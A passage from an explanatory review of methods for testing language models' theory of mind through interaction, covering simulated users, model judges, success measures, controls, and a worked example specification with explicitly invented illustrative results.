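The result also depends on the partner, since Zhou and colleagues found that models were strongly influenced by whoever they were talking to. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) tests models with copies of themselves and with GPT-4o as a fixed partner, running every GPT-4o task twice so that each side speaks first once. A fixed partner makes scores comparable, but the scores then measure how well models interact with GPT-4o in particular. Riemer and colleagues avoid pairing models with other language models, because a model playing itself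 tends to produce familiar kinds of exchange.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Simulated users are usually easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. People wrote only a short message in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulators also tended to give all their details at the start. This is a serious fault in a theory-of-mind test, because a user who volunteers everything leaves the model little to infer.

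The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Chance probably explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row can still succeed at it occasionally.

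Simulated results were a worse guide to how the agent performed with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers. An evaluation that used only simulated users would not have shown this difference.

Researchers can check a simulator before relying on it, but the checks can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested four existing sets of checks by introducing ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work, ignoring the real user's constraints or favouring one agent. No set detected more than six of the faults, none detected favouritism, and the set from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study detected none of the ten. A new set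 of checks detected all ten, though its designers already knew what the others had missed. When they used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users.

### Can models judge the result?

Model judges seem most reliable when they have to identify something visible in the transcript. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini and five people counted ten kinds of unhelpful or inconsistent behaviour in 36 conversations. The model agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. *SocialGym* (2026) compares a judge's scores with the results of 18 competitive games. The player who earned more also got the higher score in 92.5% of pairs, counting ties as half, but the judge could see in the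 transcript who had won. Agreement fell to 81.0% when the score for reaching the goal was left out.

Judgements of quality are less reliable. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at only 0.33 for gaining knowledge and 0.22 for keeping secrets, though people agreed only moderately with one another. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues add in a presentation that GPT-4 was significantly worse at judging human players than at judging models. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than the customers did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

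A single agreement figure can hide such differences. *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of emotional agents, reports an agreement of 0.825 (1 is perfect) between people and model judges across all dimensions combined. The highest it reports for a single dimension is 0.732, for believability. Pooling can raise agreement because people and models both score some dimensions high and others low, even if they disagree about which conversations were better.

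According to *SOTOPIA-π*, model judges overestimated agents trained specifically for social interaction. If developers use a judge's scores to train an agent, a different judge, preferably a human, should evaluate the result.

Human annotators are expensive, however. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spent $132,400 on recruiting and training them, because it found that models' judgements still differed substantially from people's. That came to about $7.50 for each of the 17,676 votes collected, and each vote compared single replies, not whole conversations. Annotators also had to explain their votes. Six of the ten most common topics in their comments were about the models' behaviour, and fewer were about how well the models understood others.

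As a compromise, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. The report should state whether the agents' ranking is the same with people as with simulators.

### What should count as success?

For a given partner, reward and regret always rank models the same way, but zero regret also means that a model did as well as the best possible policy would have. A model that earns 5 points a round against a stubborn partner may be playing perfectly, and only regret shows this. In most realistic tasks, nobody knows the best policy, so researchers have to use reward or task completion instead.

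Task completion is an easy measure to understand, but an automatic check of it may not match users' experience. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People playing the customer considered 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check successful, and a third of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either judgment is wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent has entered the wrong order in the database.

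User preference ratings measure something that a database check can't, but users may want different things. The participants in Gong and colleagues' study agreed little on which replies were best. People may also prefer a warm reply that leaves out what they needed to know.

Researchers must also decide how to combine several runs of the same task. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

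chance that all k runs succeed = p^k

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With three runs, this gives:

| One run | All three runs | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 99.99% |

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which brings these figures closer together. On EnactToM's standard household tasks, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of single runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 7.7% of them and at least once on 81.0%. The actual figures were 22.5% and 70.0%. For 40 tasks, this means it succeeded in all three runs on 9, in one or two runs on 19, and in none on 12.

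Juneja and colleagues emphasise success in all three runs because one success in three may be luck. This standard is sensible for an assistant that writes to colleagues every day. But a model that often succeeds at a task can get the same zero as one that never does, and the standard gets stricter with every added run. A model that succeeds 80% of the time passes all three runs on about half of its tasks, but would pass all ten on only 11%. A report should therefore also give the single-run success rate and state the number of runs.

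### Which controls explain the outcome?

If Tom arrives late, the outcome alone doesn't show why. Four additions help.

A full-information baseline gives every agent all the information. If the agents still fail, the task is hard for reasons other than differences in what they know. Juneja and colleagues also use this baseline to set a turn limit. Fully informed agents needed 9.6 turns on average, and the test allows twice as many so that agents have time to exchange information.

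A belief probe and a supplied-belief condition together help separate failures to infer a belief from failures to use it. One version of the supplied-belief condition should give the model a belief from a different episode, to check that the model isn't just responding to a hint. A simple learner or a fixed script, such as the exploring script in the household tasks of Yin and colleagues, shows how far a player can get without beliefs about its partner.

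A probe can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. If it comes before the action, in the same conversation, it may help the model as much as the reminders in SimpleToM did. If it comes at the end, as in EnactToM, the answer may reflect something the agent learned after it had to act.

A better method for a language model is to copy the conversation just before the action, ask the question in the copy and let the original continue without it. Yin and colleagues' independent prompts work on the same principle. Researchers can't copy a human player, but they can ask a random half of the players the question and see whether they act differently from the rest. The same comparison with a model would measure how much the question itself helps. Even a copied conversation shows only what the model can say when asked, not whether it was considering the belief when it acted.

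### Objections to testing by interaction

Outcomes depend on planning, memory and writing as well as theory of mind. The controls only partly separate these, because a model may plan well with one belief in the prompt but badly when it must also keep track of a long conversation. How much this matters depends on the test's purpose. A company choosing an assistant may care only whether Tom arrives on time, while a researcher trying to improve the assistant needs to know what went wrong.

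Live tests are also expensive and hard to repeat. A human partner never behaves exactly the same way twice, and companies change their models. A fixed set of scripted partners allows comparisons over time, and a smaller study can then test whether the results hold with human partners. Juneja and colleagues generate new tasks as models improve but recommend keeping the old ones for comparison.

Question-based tests remain useful for diagnosis. They are cheap to run, they can include thousands of items, and researchers can change only one detail of a story at a time. If an assistant fails to inform Tom, researchers can ask it a few questions about who opened which message to check whether it misread the evidence. These tests are most informative when they concern the same situation in which the model has to act.

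### Building tests from recorded failures

Situations invented for a test may not be the ones in which agents actually go wrong. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, instead took cases from MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 annotated records of language-model agents working together. They looked at failures labelled as misalignment between agents and turned a record into a test item only if:

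- another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge;
- the acting agent failed to take it into account;
- the record showed what a better-coordinated action would have been; and
- they could write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

In one item, a coding agent enters hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23. A testing agent then checks how the schedule behaves. The reference answer is that the coding agent believes the format is valid and that the testing agent should check the format first.

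Of the 242 records that Ishfaq and Melo examined, only 39 met all four conditions, and 36 of those came from one system, MetaGPT. So most failures between agents, even those labelled as misalignment, did not yield a clear test of theory of mind. Two annotators agreed on 17 of 18 records in a trial, but eight of these were easy to exclude because one "agent" only ran code.

The scoring is weaker than the selection because a program counts an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the items, but the training barely changed the model, so the experiment does not show whether training on such items helps.

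The items also turn an interaction back into a question about a fixed text. Designers could instead restart the agents just before the mistake and see what they do. The test would also need similar cases in which the partner *did* know what it needed to, since otherwise a model could do well by always assuming that its partner is misinformed.

### A small test specification

A test based on the office example could use three versions of Tom. The first has missed the notice about the new time, and the second has read it. The third has also read it, but a colleague has wrongly told him that the move was cancelled, so if the assistant only mentions one o'clock, he will think that time is out of date. The assistant earns 10 points if Tom arrives on time, but loses 2 for giving the new time and another 2 for correcting the rumour.

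| The message | Tom missed the notice | Tom read it | Tom heard the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the time | 0 | **10** | 0 |
| Gives the new time | **8** | 8 | −2 |
| Gives the time and corrects the rumour | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Each version calls for a different message, shown in bold. Riemer and colleagues' measure comes to 30 / 9 = 3.3 points. The best fixed policy is to correct the rumour every time, with an average regret of (2 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 2.0. A model needs an average regret below 2.0 to show that it adapts.

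The rest of the specification is as follows:

1. Write 60 office situations with different people and events, each in three versions that differ only in what the colleague has seen or heard. The assistant can read all the relevant messages.
2. Ask only for a message about the slides. Tell the assistant to keep it short, but not to consider what the colleague knows.
3. Have a program play the colleague. A model judge identifies which facts the message contains, and people check a sample of its decisions.
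4. Run each version three times, which gives 540 messages per condition. Report the average regret and the share of versions in which the assistant chose the best message every time.
5. Repeat the test with the colleague's belief supplied, and again with the belief, the colleague's rules for acting on messages and the points all supplied.
6. Ask what time the colleague expects the meeting to start, in a copy of each conversation. In a separate set of runs, ask this in the conversation itself to measure how much the question helps.
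7. Have people play the colleague in 20 of the situations, and report whether the models keep the same order.

These invented results for four models show how to read the test:

| Model | Regret, no help | Regret, belief supplied | Regret, everything supplied | Probes correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 95% | Can state the belief but doesn't use it unprompted |
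| B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 45% | Often fails to work out the belief |
| C | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 95% | Can't get from the belief to the right message |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 95% | Sends everyone the full correction |

Model D gets Tom to the meeting on time in every version, so it would get full marks on a test that scored only whether he arrived on time.
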